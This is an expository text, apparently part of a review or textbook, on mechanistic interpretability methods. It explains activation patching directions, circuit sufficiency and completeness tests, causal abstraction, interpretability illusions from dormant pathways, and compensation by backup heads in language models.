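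Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, separated the choices more carefully, using an analysis plan fixed in advance. He ran circuit-finding software on the two-name task with 15,840 combinations of settings, all taken from published tools, and summarised each circuit in a short statement of which layers perform the task and how widely the computation is spread. About half of the combinations, 7,561, produced a circuit. Two of these combinations chosen at random led to different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement was that the early layers perform the task, followed by the statement that the late layers do. Fixing the measure of success reduced the disagreement more than fixing any other single choice, to 59.4%.

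The headline figure overstates how much the circuits disagree about location, because the statements also describe a circuit's size, which depends heavily on the settings. When Mahale compared circuits of the same size and considered only the layers, 27.1% of pairs disagreed. For random circuits of the same size, 38.2% of pairs disagreed, so the software was finding real structure, though it was less stable than a single published circuit suggests. His study covers one small model and one task, and more than half of the surviving combinations used the same measure of success.

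Other results depend less on the choice of altered input or measure. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) examined how a protein model detects repeated sequences. Different ways of altering the input gave circuits of different sizes, but these circuits shared a core of components, and a circuit found with one kind of alteration reproduced the behaviour about as well under the others. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that its conclusions stayed qualitatively the same under a measure that compares the model's full output distributions. How much these choices affect the results seems to depend on the task, so researchers have to check each time.

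One response is to fix the choices for everyone. A circuit-finding competition, described in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), supplied a set partner for every prompt. Entries can be compared because they all concern the same contrast, but that contrast may not be the right one for other questions. Results can also be highly repeatable once the choices are fixed. In the copying task described earlier, the ranking of all 144 heads was almost the same on two separate sets of prompts (rank correlation 0.974).

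### Patching in two directions

We can patch in either direction between a pair of prompts. In denoising, we run the model on the altered prompt and insert a component's value from the original, to see whether the behaviour comes back. In noising, we run it on the original prompt and insert the value from the altered one, to see whether the behaviour breaks. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two can give very different results.

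Suppose two components, A and B, feed a gate. Both are 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the altered one, so the gate's output also changes from 1 to 0, whether it is an AND gate or an OR gate. We patch only A.

| Gate | Denoising A | Noising A |
|---|---|---|
| AND | output stays 0 | output falls from 1 to 0 |
| OR | output rises from 0 to 1 | output stays 1 |

Denoising A alone doesn't reveal its role in the AND gate because B is still 0, and noising A alone doesn't reveal its role in the OR gate because B is still 1. The direction of patching therefore determines the conditions under which we test A, much as d did in the circuit we began with. An OR-like arrangement can occur in a model when one head backs up another, and an AND-like one when a later component needs two inputs at once.

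To measure the difference, let Y(r, c) be the output when the rest of the model runs on prompt r and the component takes its value from prompt c. Write o for the original prompt and a for the altered one. Then

denoising effect = Y(a, o) − Y(a, a)

noising effect = Y(o, o) − Y(o, a)

Subtracting the first from the second gives what Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, call the interaction:

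interaction = Y(o, o) − Y(o, a) − Y(a, o) + Y(a, a)

It is 1 for the AND gate and −1 for the OR gate. It is 0 if the effects of the component and of everything that bypasses it simply add together, and the direction then makes no difference.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues proved that the interaction is limited by how much the change of prompt alters the component, how much it alters the rest of the model, and how non-linear the later computation is. Very similar prompts should therefore give similar results in both directions, and they did. When the two prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, ranking GPT-2 small's heads by either effect gave nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.996. For the two-name task, the correlation was 0.919 when they swapped the names but 0.509 when they used three random names. In the larger GPT-2 medium, the correlation with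 random names was only 0.15. The direction of patching therefore matters most for the random-name prompt, which removes the most information.

Denoising can also make a late component seem responsible for work done earlier. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination. If the altered prompt consists of two random words, restoring the neuron's output is enough to bring back "Prize", because that output already reflects the head's work. Restoring only the head's output has no effect, because "Peace" is still missing. Denoising therefore misses the head, whereas noising detects both components.

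### Four questions about a circuit

Researchers also patch whole circuits. If we treat the circuit as one component and everything else as its surroundings, we can patch either one in either direction, so we can ask four questions.

| Property | What we patch | What we ask |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | the circuit's original values into the altered run | Does the behaviour come back? |
| Necessity | the circuit's altered values into the original run | Does the behaviour disappear? |
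| Completeness | the surroundings' original values into the altered run | Does the behaviour stay away? |
| Independence | the surroundings' altered values into the original run | Does the behaviour survive? |

A circuit has each property if the answer is yes. The tests for sufficiency and independence both combine original values in the circuit with altered values around it, but they differ in which part goes on computing. In the sufficiency test, the surroundings can respond to the circuit's values, while in the independence test, the circuit can respond to its surroundings.

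In a chain of two components, u copies the input, w copies u, and the output copies w. The original input is 1 and the altered one is 0. One proposed circuit contains only w, and another contains both u and w. Both pass the first two tests, because setting w to 1 turns the output on and setting w to 0 turns the output off. But u is outside the smaller circuit. Patching u to 1 in the altered run also sets w to 1 and restores the behaviour, so the smaller circuit is incomplete. Patching u to 0 in the original run turns w off, so the smaller circuit isn't independent either. The larger circuit passes both of these tests because it leaves no component outside to patch.

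In an experiment on a toy network, several candidate circuits had perfect scores for sufficiency and necessity, and only completeness and independence singled out one of them. But versions of that circuit with the same components and different connections all scored the same.

Wang and colleagues use "completeness" for a more demanding test, in which the circuit and the full model must still behave alike after the same heads are knocked out of both. Their circuit passed when they chose the heads at random or by type. But when they searched for the worst case, they found sets of heads for which the circuit's score gap differed from the full model's by up to 3.09, nearly as much as the normal gap of 3.56.

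### Causal relevance and causal role

Even a complete set of patching results may not show what a component does, particularly if the measured effect is too coarse. Jonas and Kording (2017) demonstrated this in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* They simulated the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers and games consoles, and removed its 3,510 transistors one at a time. After each removal, they checked whether the chip could still start Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing any one of the remaining 385 stopped one or two.

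Jonas and Kording found transistors whose removal stopped only Donkey Kong. As they point out, these transistors carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, and are not specific to any game. Their experiment explains why a game starts rather than fails, and a game will fail if any step it needs goes wrong. To learn that a transistor helps with addition, we would need a narrower contrast, such as why a sum came out as 8 rather than 6.

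Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, distinguish a component's causal relevance from its causal role. Ablation or patching can establish relevance by showing that changing a component affects a behaviour. The component's role is the operation it performs, and several operations may be consistent with the same effect. In one of their examples, suddenly silencing a brain region in zebra finches disrupts their song at once, but the song recovers after permanent damage to the same region. The immediate effect comes partly from the sudden disruption of other circuits, so it is weak evidence of what the region itself does.

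Hu and colleagues advise researchers to state the operation they propose and use it to make further predictions about where and when an intervention should have an effect, which later quantities should change, and which should stay about the same. Wang and colleagues did this for some of the heads they studied. If the inhibition heads steer the name movers away from "John", patching the inhibition heads should make the name movers attend more to "John" and less to "Mary", and it did. If the name movers copy whatever they attend to, each should raise the score of any name it attends to fully. When Wang and colleagues simulated this, the name was among a name mover's five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

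The evidence about the duplicate-token heads is weaker. Wang and colleagues showed that these heads attend to earlier copies of a word, even in random text, and that patching them affects the answer. But they did not check the heads' weights to confirm that the heads copy the word's position, so they showed that the heads matter more firmly than they showed what the heads do.

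## The inputs a component receives inside a model

A component's rule covers every input it could receive, but the parts before it may supply only some of them. The carry circuit in a computer's adder is an example. To add one column of binary digits, it takes two digits, a and b, and a carry c from the previous column, and computes the next carry:

next carry = (a AND b) OR (c AND (a XOR b))

XOR gives 1 when exactly one of its inputs is 1, so it differs from OR only when both inputs are 1. The adder's OR gate never receives two 1s, because a and b would have to be both 1 and also different. Replacing the OR gate with an XOR gate therefore never changes the output in the adder, but would change it a quarter of the time if the gate were tested alone with the four input pairs equally frequent.

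More generally, let R be the set of inputs that the rest of the system ever supplies to a component. If two rules agree on every input in R, replacing one with the other doesn't change any effect we measure. If a two-input gate receives only k of the four possible input pairs, 2^(4−k) of the sixteen possible rules, including its own, behave identically in that position. The adder's OR gate receives three of the four pairs, so OR and one other rule behave identically there.

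Neural networks restrict their components' inputs too. In GPT-2 small, an MLP layer computes 3,072 neuron activations from a vector of 768 numbers. The activations therefore can't all vary independently, and real text produces only some of the combinations that the weights allow. An experimenter who overwrites the activations can give the next part of the model an input that it would never otherwise receive.

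### Causal abstraction

Anyone who claims that a network follows a simple algorithm needs a criterion for when this is true. Geiger and colleagues use causal abstraction, which compares a detailed causal model L with a simpler one, H. One map, τ, translates states of L into states of H. Another, ω, translates interventions on L into interventions on H. H is an abstraction of L if

τ(result of running L under i) = result of running H under ω(i)

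for every intervention i that ω covers. The two models must agree about what happens when someone intervenes, as well as about what happens when nobody does. In the most common kind, a constructive abstraction, each variable of H corresponds to its own group of variables in L, and H leaves out any variables that belong to no group.

Their example is the circuit of three XNOR gates, which decides whether two pairs of objects show the same relation. One gate gives b₁ = 1 when the first pair matches, another gives b₂ = 1 when the second pair matches, and the last gives c = 1 when b₁ = b₂. A small neural network can do the same with four inputs that are each 0 or 1. Its first layer computes

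h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄), h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃)

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. The sum p = h₁ + h₂ is 0 if the first pair matches and 1 if it doesn't, and q = h₃ + h₄ does the same for the second pair. The remaining layers give

y = ReLU(|p − q| − 0.99(p + q))

The factor 0.99 has to enter with a minus sign, or the network would give the wrong answer when both pairs differ.

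| p | q | y | c in the circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 0 |

To show that the circuit is an abstraction of the network, Geiger and colleagues match b₁ with the pair h₁ and h₂, and count b₁ as 1 when the two are equal. They treat b₂ the same way, and count c as 1 when y is 0. If we then patch h₁ and h₂ from a run on any of the sixteen inputs into a run on any other, the network's answer will always match the circuit's prediction.

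But h₁ and h₂ are never both 1, because x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁ can't both be positive. If we set both to 1 by hand, they are equal, so the map counts the first pair as matching. In the network, however, p is now 2, so if the second pair matches, y is 2 − 1.98 = 0.02, and the network answers "different" where the circuit answers "same". This doesn't refute the abstraction, because a constructive abstraction covers only values that some input can produce. A slightly different map, which counts b₁ as 1 only when h₁ and h₂ are both 0, would have predicted the network's answer here too, but the two maps agree on every actual input, so we can't use those inputs to decide which is better.

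Trained networks seldom match an algorithm perfectly, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of patches that give the predicted answer. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) notes that they usually estimate it from a random sample of inputs because there are too many to try. A high score therefore depends on which inputs they sampled and on the values those inputs produce.

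Trained networks also tend to spread a variable over many neurons. Geiger and colleagues describe a network trained on the matching task in which no group of neurons corresponded to b₁ or b₂, although certain directions in the space of activations (weighted combinations of neurons) did. Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds such directions by training, adjusting a direction until patching along it makes the network give the answers that the algorithm predicts. Researchers mostly restrict themselves to directions and other linear combinations for good reason, since Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that, under mild assumptions, every network implements every algorithm if we allow arbitrarily complicated translations.

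### Two inputs that are always equal

An online post, *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, argues that an abstraction can satisfy the formal definition and still attribute the output to the wrong variable. Suppose a model has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, that are always equal, so that only (0, 0) and (1, 1) occur. The output copies x₁ and does not depend on x₂. In a simpler model, the output copies a single variable, z. The simpler model is accurate if z corresponds to x₁, but if z corresponds to x₂, it attributes the output to an input that has no effect.

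The second proposal can still pass. The post's version of the definition requires that each intervention on the simpler model have some operation on the detailed model with a matching result. For "set z to 1", we can choose the operation that sets both inputs to 1. Then x₂ and the output are both 1, as the simpler model predicts. Setting both inputs to 0 works likewise. The mistake appears only if the inputs later differ. On the input (1, 0), the simpler model predicts 0, but the real output is 1.

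A commenter proposed stating the condition x₁ = x₂ in the explanation. Models often learn mechanisms that work on nearly all the inputs they receive, and the commenter wanted to allow explanations of typical behaviour as long as they specify when they hold. The post's author replied that the condition would guarantee correct predictions but wouldn't make the simpler model a good account of the mechanism.

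x₂ has no effect on the output, even when it equals x₁, and changing one input at a time would reveal this. Starting from (0, 0), setting x₂ alone to 1 leaves the output at 0, while setting x₁ alone to 1 turns it on. Both interventions create a combination of inputs that never normally occurs, so a strict rule against leaving the normal range would forbid them. But no part of this model reads both inputs. The part that produces the output reads only x₁, which is 0 or 1 as usual. The relevant test is whether each later part still receives inputs from its own normal range.

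Suppose instead that the model has an alarm that goes off when x₁ and x₂ differ. The two always match on normal inputs, so the alarm stays silent, but changing either one alone would set it off. We might then mistake the alarm's effect for the effect of the input we changed.

### Switching on a dormant pathway

Patching along a direction can trigger such an alarm even when both states used in the patch are normal. Consider a component whose state is a pair of numbers, (u, v). The first number varies between inputs, but no later part reads it. Later parts do read v, which is 0 on every input. To patch along a direction w of length 1, we use the rule

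patched = original + [(source − original) · w] w

where the dot multiplies matching entries and adds the products. Let the original state be (1, 0), the source (−1, 0) and the direction (1, 1)/√2. The difference between the states is (−2, 0), and the part of it along w is (−1, −1). The patched state is therefore (0, −1).

| What we patch | Resulting state | Value that later parts read |
|---|---|---|
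| nothing | (1, 0) | 0 |
| u alone | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| v alone | (1, 0) | 0 |
| the whole state | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| along (1, 1)/√2 | (0, −1) | −1 |

Only the last patch changes the output, and it does so by giving v a value that never occurs. The unread number differs between the two inputs, and the diagonal direction turns that difference into a change in v.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, described this possibility and looked for it in GPT-2 small. They call a direction like u disconnected and one like v dormant. MLP layers have many disconnected directions because each layer converts its 3,072 activations back into 768 numbers, which leaves at least 2,304 dimensions of variation with no effect on its output.

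They used the two-name task and examined an MLP layer between the inhibition heads, which pass on the position of the repeated name, and the name movers, which use it. Earlier work had found that this layer contributes little. They used DAS to train a direction in the layer to carry the position, then patched it between sentences that differed only in the order of the names. They measured the percentage by which each patch reduced the gap between the two names' scores. A reduction of 100% closes the gap, and a negative percentage means the gap grew.

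| What they patched | Fall in score gap | Answers that switched |
|---|---|---|
| whole MLP layer | −8% | 0% |
| trained direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| the same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| the same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

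In the MLP layer, patching one direction removed nearly half the gap, although patching everything in the layer removed none of it. Removing the disconnected part of the direction eliminated most of this effect, even though that part does nothing by itself. Makelov and colleagues called this an interpretability illusion, but they did not reject the method, because the direction it found in the residual stream kept most of its effect and passed their further checks.

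Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, objected to the word "illusion". They regard such effects as facts about how networks represent information, and think that well-supported cases would reveal latent causal structure. They also found the evidence from GPT-2 weak, because the patch switched only 4.2% of answers, compared with about 85% success in their own study of another model. They concluded that the search had found nothing relevant. Makelov and colleagues had argued that the score gap is the better measure, because several components contribute to the answer and one can matter a great deal without switching the answer by itself.

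Wu and colleagues' other argument uses a toy network whose three hidden values on input x are (x, 0, x). The output is twice the second value plus the third, which equals x, so the third value carries the signal. If we patch the third value from a run on 5 into a run on 1, the output is 5. Patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2 instead gives hidden values of (3, 2, 1), so the output is again 5, but through the dormant second value. Makelov and colleagues would test a direction by removing its disconnected part and patching along the rest. For the direction (0, 0, 1), the rest is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Wu and colleagues calculate that patching along it gives 1.8 rather than 5, so the direction that carries the signal fails the test.

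That figure depends on leaving the shortened direction with a length below 1. If we rescale it, as the patching rule requires, the output is 5 and the direction passes. But the diagonal direction then passes too, because the output of such a small network depends on only one direction. With or without rescaling, the test can't distinguish the two. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial in the toy network, since rotating the axes of the hidden layer swaps the two directions' roles.

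The comparison with the whole MLP layer doesn't depend on this test. Patching the whole layer puts it into a state it reaches on a real sentence, and doing so didn't reduce the score gap. The trained direction therefore doesn't explain why GPT-2 normally answers "Mary" rather than "John". It may still show what the layer could be made to do, which is the kind of discovery Wu and colleagues have in mind.

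### Interventions that leave the normal range

Checking that a patch is not unusually large won't rule out the problem. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that a patch along a direction never moves a state by more than the distance between the original and source states. In the example above, that distance is 2, and the patch moves the state by only about 1.41. The patched state (0, −1) is also no further from zero than the normal states.

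Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that interventions often produce states outside the normal range. They tested DAS, sparse autoencoders and mean-difference patching, which adds the average difference between two classes of input. All three produced sets of states that differed from normal ones by more than the baseline comparison.

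They call a departure harmless if later parts ignore it, and pernicious if it activates a pathway that normal inputs never use. The same patch can do either, as one of their examples shows. A state of four numbers feeds three units:

unit 1 = ReLU(0.75x₁ + 0.25x₂ + 0.5x₄ − 0.5)

unit 2 = ReLU(x₂ − 0.5)

unit 3 = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄)

The score is the sum of the units, and the network answers "A" if the score is positive. Each class has two normal states. The average difference between the classes is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and adding it to either B state makes the network answer "A".

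| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| first B state, patched | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| second B state, patched | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Neither patched state occurs normally. In the first, the answer comes entirely from unit 3, which is inactive on every normal input. In the second, the units still take exactly the values they take for a real A. Someone who recorded only the answers would count both patches as successes.

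Grant and colleagues reduced such departures by adding a penalty for them to DAS training. In a large language model, the penalty didn't make the patches less accurate. They warn that smaller departures can still activate hidden pathways, and they had no general method for identifying the harmful ones.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested such methods by adding hidden pathways to four language models with between 124 million and 7 billion parameters. The pathways stayed inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before. They then repeated each intervention with the pathways switched off to see which successes depended on the pathways.

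They then checked whether distance from normal states could identify successes that came through a hidden pathway. A perfect measure would score 1 and guessing would score 0.5. When the models had to choose between "he" and "she", two common distance measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46, so these successes tended to be closer to normal states than genuine ones.

Liu and Chen got better results with a test further downstream, which repeated the intervention while keeping each later neuron within the range it has on normal prompts with the same answer. If this lowered the model's confidence in its answer, the answer had depended on unusual activity. The test scored between 0.82 and 1.00 when the hidden pathway pushed individual neurons out of range. When every neuron stayed within its own range and only the combination was unusual, it scored between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models.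 First projecting the activity onto nearby normal combinations helped in some models but was not reliable.

Training makes the problem worse because DAS rewards any direction that gives the right answer. In the "he" or "she" task, 81–100% of DAS's successes relied mainly on the planted pathways when those pathways pushed individual neurons out of range.

Planted pathways show that this can happen, but they don't show how often it happens in ordinary models. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on individual neurons leaving their range. In unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, the share was about 30% in one setting, a subject-verb agreement task in which Liu and Chen had barred DAS from the directions that normally carry the signal. The low figures are reassuring only about individual neurons, because the test often misses unusual combinations of their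 values.

### Neurons whose meaning changes with the dataset

A description of a component can also be too broad when nobody has intervened. A common way to interpret a neuron is to find the sentences that activate it most and look for what they share. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi et al., 2021) showed that this interpretation can depend on where the sentences come from. Neuron 221 in BERT, an early language model, seemed to mean something different in each of three datasets. The same problem affected combinations of neurons.

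Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the effect partly to the geometry of BERT's internal space and partly to the datasets, each of which contains only a narrow slice of possible English sentences. To see how a narrow dataset can mislead, suppose a neuron's activation is the sum of two scores, one for how formal a sentence is and one for how many dates it mentions. Contracts are all about equally formal, so in a collection of contracts, the sentences that activate the neuron most will be those with the most dates. In a collection of chat messages, which seldom mention dates, they will be the most formal ones. A researcher who reads only the contracts may therefore call it a date neuron, while one who reads only the chat messages may call it a formality neuron. Each label fits the sentences that researcher read, even though the neuron computes the same sum in both collections.

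*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) suggests that some neurons may be less vulnerable to this effect. It studied neurons that promote a specific next token, which are more likely to do the same thing in any context. The prompts that most activated each neuron came from at least two parts of a large, varied text collection. The effect could still occur if a neuron activated most strongly in only one kind of text, and the study did not examine lower activations.

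Varied text doesn't help with a neuron like the "polarity" neuron described earlier, because its strongest activations are negative and so never appear among the highest ones. Researchers now often have a language model write the description from the passages that activate the neuron most. This is faster, but the description still covers only those passages.

### The range to state

An explanation based on a component's rule should include both the prompts it covers and the inputs the component receives on them, because very different prompts can give a component the same input. Geiger and colleagues mention a task in which a model judges whether a price lies between two numbers. If the part that compares the numbers receives the same kind of input for Turkish lira as for Canadian dollars, an explanation that works for dollars should also work for lira. We can check whether the inputs are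 similar by recording them on the lira prompts. Familiar-looking prompts need checking too, because they may give the component an input it has never received before.

The range should cover combinations of inputs as well as individual values. In the XNOR network, for example, h₁ and h₂ can each be 1, but they can't both be 1 on the same input. When part of the evidence comes from an intervention, the same requirement applies to the components that read the altered values. Otherwise the result may depend on a pathway like unit 3.

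The range of inputs an explanation must cover depends on its purpose. For the intact adder, it is enough to say that the last gate outputs 1 when exactly one of its inputs is 1 and 0 when neither is. This doesn't specify the gate's output for two 1s, but the intact adder's behaviour doesn't depend on it. That output does matter if we want to predict what happens after someone replaces the adder's XOR gate with an OR gate. When a, b and c are all 1, the last gate then receives two 1s, and the carry is correct only if that gate is an OR gate rather than an XOR gate.

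## What later parts of a model do with a component's output

Many changes to a component's rule alter its output, unlike the swap of OR for XOR in the adder. Later parts of the system can then pass the difference on, cancel it, magnify it or reverse it.

### Sensitivity

Suppose a component adds a small vector w to the residual stream. Let s be the rest of the stream at that point, and let y be what we measure at the end, such as the gap between two names' scores. Then

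y(s + w) − y(s) ≈ J(s) · w

J(s), the sensitivity of y, consists of the rates at which y changes with each entry of the stream. The component's rule and inputs determine w, while the later computation and the rest of the stream determine J.

In the two-gate circuit, the sensitivity of the output to c was 1 − d, so it was always 1 or 0. In a network it can also be negative. Suppose a later part multiplies two entries of the stream, u and k, so that y = ku. The sensitivity of y to u is then k. A component that adds 0.1 to u raises y by 0.1 when k is 1, lowers it by 0.1 when k is −1, and has no effect on it when k is 0.

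The formula is reliable only for small changes. A unit that computes ReLU(u − 1) has a sensitivity of 0 when u is 0, but adding 3 to u raises the unit's output to 2.

If two rules f and f′ always give similar outputs, the average effect of swapping them is

Δ ≈ E over x from D of [J(x) · (f(x) − f′(x))]

As with the gates, we can't find this by multiplying the average sensitivity by the average difference between the rules, because the two may vary together.

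### One neuron in different contexts

When asked for a number between 1 and 30, Qwen3-4B strongly favours 17, though any number in the range is acceptable. Huang and Liu (2026) used this task in *When Every Choice Is Correct* to study how one neuron's effect depends on the prompt. In each of three related models, they identified an MLP neuron that strongly influences the choice. When the range was 1 to 40, setting Qwen3-4B's neuron to zero raised the share of 17s from 2% to 77%.

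Huang and Liu then moved the neuron's activation slightly up and down on prompts with seven different ranges, and recorded how the probabilities of the possible first digits changed. The direct response is the change that the neuron's output would cause if no later layer reacted to it. The full response includes those reactions. They compared responses between ranges using the cosine, which is 1 when two responses point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. They also measured how much of the difference between ranges disappeared when they held the outputs of later MLP layers fixed.

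| Model | Mean cosine, direct responses | Mean cosine, full responses | Difference removed by fixing later MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.996 | 0.66 | 69% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 0.993 | 0.53 | 60% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.998 | 0.78 | 85% |

The direct responses were bound to be similar, because a neuron always writes along the same vector and fixed weights convert the stream into scores. The full responses differ much more, and the later MLP layers account for most of the difference. However, Huang and Liu did not repeat the blocking test on a comparable neuron, so these layers may respond this way to any change of similar size. The figures are also averages from earlier experiments, and Huang and Liu no longer had the individual results.

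Later layers can weaken or strengthen the neuron's effect. For numbers from 21 to 40, the direct response was about 0.07 in size, but the full response was only about 0.02. On a prompt asking for a number from 1 to 40, setting the neuron to zero changed the answer from 23 to 17. Measured before the final rescaling, the loss of the neuron's own output made up only 7% of the resulting change in the preference between first digits 1 and 2, while changes in the outputs of four later MLP layers made up 87%. These percentages come from adding up each part's contribution, not from blocking each part in turn.

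Whether a shift in the scores changes the answer depends on how close the alternatives were. On one prompt for a number from 1 to 30, a small increase in the neuron's activation lowered the log-odds of 7 over 5 as the second digit from 0.39 to −0.03, and the answer changed from 17 to 15. On another wording, a slightly larger increase lowered the log-odds by nearly as much, 0.36, but they started at 10.93, so the answer stayed 17. Huang and Liu chose the first prompt because it was the only one of eighteen on which an edit changed the model's answer.

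Altering the neuron has a strong effect, but that doesn't mean the neuron explains why the model responds differently to different prompts. Asking for a number with equal probabilities changes the distribution of answers considerably. When Huang and Liu copied the neuron's activation between such prompts and ordinary ones, this closed on average only 0.1% to 1.7% of the gap between the two distributions, depending on the model. In a related test on two of the models, copying the whole residual stream at the same layer closed 42% and 35% of the gap.

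### A shared signal with different effects

A change can affect which answer a model picks even when the change is the same for every question. Shu (2026), in *Shared Relations, Specific Choices*, gave GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B facts such as "Lina is red and Niko is blue", followed by a question about one of the two people. In the middle layers, part of each model's state depended on whether the two colours matched. Measured by squared length, 94%, 87% and 82% of this signal in the three models, respectively, was the same whichever person the question was about.

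It's not obvious how a signal about whether the colours match could help the model choose Lina's colour over Niko's. Shu's algebra gives the answer. Let a and b be the two people's colours, each coded as 1 or −1. Let r be 1 if the question is about Lina and −1 if it is about Niko, and let m be the score of colour 1 minus the score of colour −1. We can then measure how well the model picks the right person's colour by

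G = average of r(a − b)m over the eight combinations of a, b and r

Now add abεv to the middle-layer state, where v is the direction of the shared signal and ε is small. The change in m is approximately abεκ, where κ = J · v is the sensitivity to this direction for that combination. Since a² = b² = 1, the change in G is

change in G ≈ ε × average of r(b − a)κ

If κ is the same for all eight combinations, this average is zero. When the colours differ, ab is always −1, so the edit makes the same change to the state in all four cases. If that change always made later layers favour red, it would help when red was the right answer and hurt just as much when red was wrong. The shared signal can affect the choice only if later layers respond to it differently depending on the colours and the question.

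Shu found that adding the same amount of the same vector to Qwen2.5 raised G by 0.0030 on one set of prompts and lowered it by 0.0022 on another. In Llama-3.2, adding the vector raised G on both sets. The sets differed in both their wording and their answer words (orange and purple in one, red and blue in the other), so we can't tell which difference reversed the sign. The effects are only a few thousandths of a unit on the scale of the model's raw scores, so they show that the sign can change but not that this signal has much influence on the answer.

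To find out how the effect reached the output, Shu edited the signal while keeping the outputs of selected late attention layers, late MLP layers or both at the values they had without the edit. Subtracting the results from one another separates the paths by the kinds of late layer they pass through. The table gives the rate at which each group of paths changes G, in thousandths.

| Late layers on the path | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
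|---|---|---|
| neither kind | +4.2 | −0.7 |
| attention only | +4.2 | −12.7 |
| MLP only | −2.5 | −0.1 |
| attention and MLP | −0.6 | +6.0 |
| all paths | +5.2 | −7.4 |

In Llama, paths through attention alone reduced G, and paths that went on through the MLP layers reversed nearly half of that reduction. Measuring only the total would hide these opposite effects.

Shu also compared what a late layer adds to G in an ordinary run with how it passes on a change in the shared signal. The last MLP layer in Qwen2.5 raised G in ordinary runs but passed on the change with a negative sign. One attention layer in Llama did the reverse. We therefore can't use a layer's usual contribution to the answer to infer how it will respond when an earlier component changes.

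### Strong activity with no effect

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) describe a part that is often strongly active without mattering to the output. They split the weight matrices of a small language model (four layers, 67 million parameters) into about 10,000 simple parts that the model uses. On average, about 205 of them matter at any one position in the text.

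"Active" has two senses here. A piece's activation measures how strongly it responds to the incoming vector. Its causal importance is a separately trained network's estimate, between 0 and 1, of whether removing the piece would change the model's output.

One component activates strongly on linking verbs such as "is", "was" and "seems", but it is usually important only when a word like "it", "there" or "here" comes earlier. For example, it matters on the verb in "There is a theorem", but not in "The inner product can be written as".

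The reason lies in how attention works. To decide how much attention to pay to an earlier word, a head compares a query vector from the current word with a key vector from the earlier one. A query piece and a key piece together contribute

contribution to attention score = q × c × k

where q is the activation of the query piece, k is that of the key piece, and c measures how well their weights fit together at that distance. The piece that responds to linking verbs is a query piece. The score's sensitivity to q is c × k, so if no earlier word activates a matching key piece, k is close to zero and even a large q has almost no effect.

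Bushnaq and colleagues note that later layers can also suppress an active piece's effect, but they attribute this case to the missing key. Of the two key pieces that best fit this query, one responds to "it" and the other to "there", "here" and "it". The match is fairly crude, because a linking verb sometimes attends to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. The evidence comes mainly from the weights and patterns of activity.

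Calling this component a detector of linking verbs would describe when it activates but not how it affects the output. Within the model, it works more like one input to an AND gate, whose other input comes from an earlier word.

### Direct and total effects

A component's direct effect is how its output changes the model's final output without going through later components. We can measure it by removing the component while holding the outputs of all later components fixed. The total effect also includes the resulting changes in later components' outputs. The two effects can differ greatly if a later component compensates for the removal.

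Suppose an attention head adds 2.0 to the score of the right name. When we remove the head, a later backup head that normally contributes nothing adds 1.4. Then

total effect = 2.0 − 1.4 = 0.6

An experimenter who removes the head and lets the rest of the model run will see the score fall by only 0.6.

In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues found backup heads that compensate when the name movers, the heads that copy the right name, are removed. McGrath and colleagues described similar compensation in 2023 as the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when it loses one. According to Hu and colleagues, Rushing and Nanda found in 2024 that later components only partly compensate for a missing attention head, and that the amount of compensation varies from input to input.

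A model can seem to repair the loss of a component without any backup component. Before a transformer turns the final residual stream into scores, it rescales the stream to a standard size. Suppose the stream is (6, 8) and the score is its first entry divided by the stream's length. The length is 10, so the score is 0.6. If we remove a head that wrote (3, 4), the stream becomes (3, 4) and its length becomes 5, so the score is still 0.6. The head supplied half of the stream, but removing it doesn't change the score because the other half points in the same direction.

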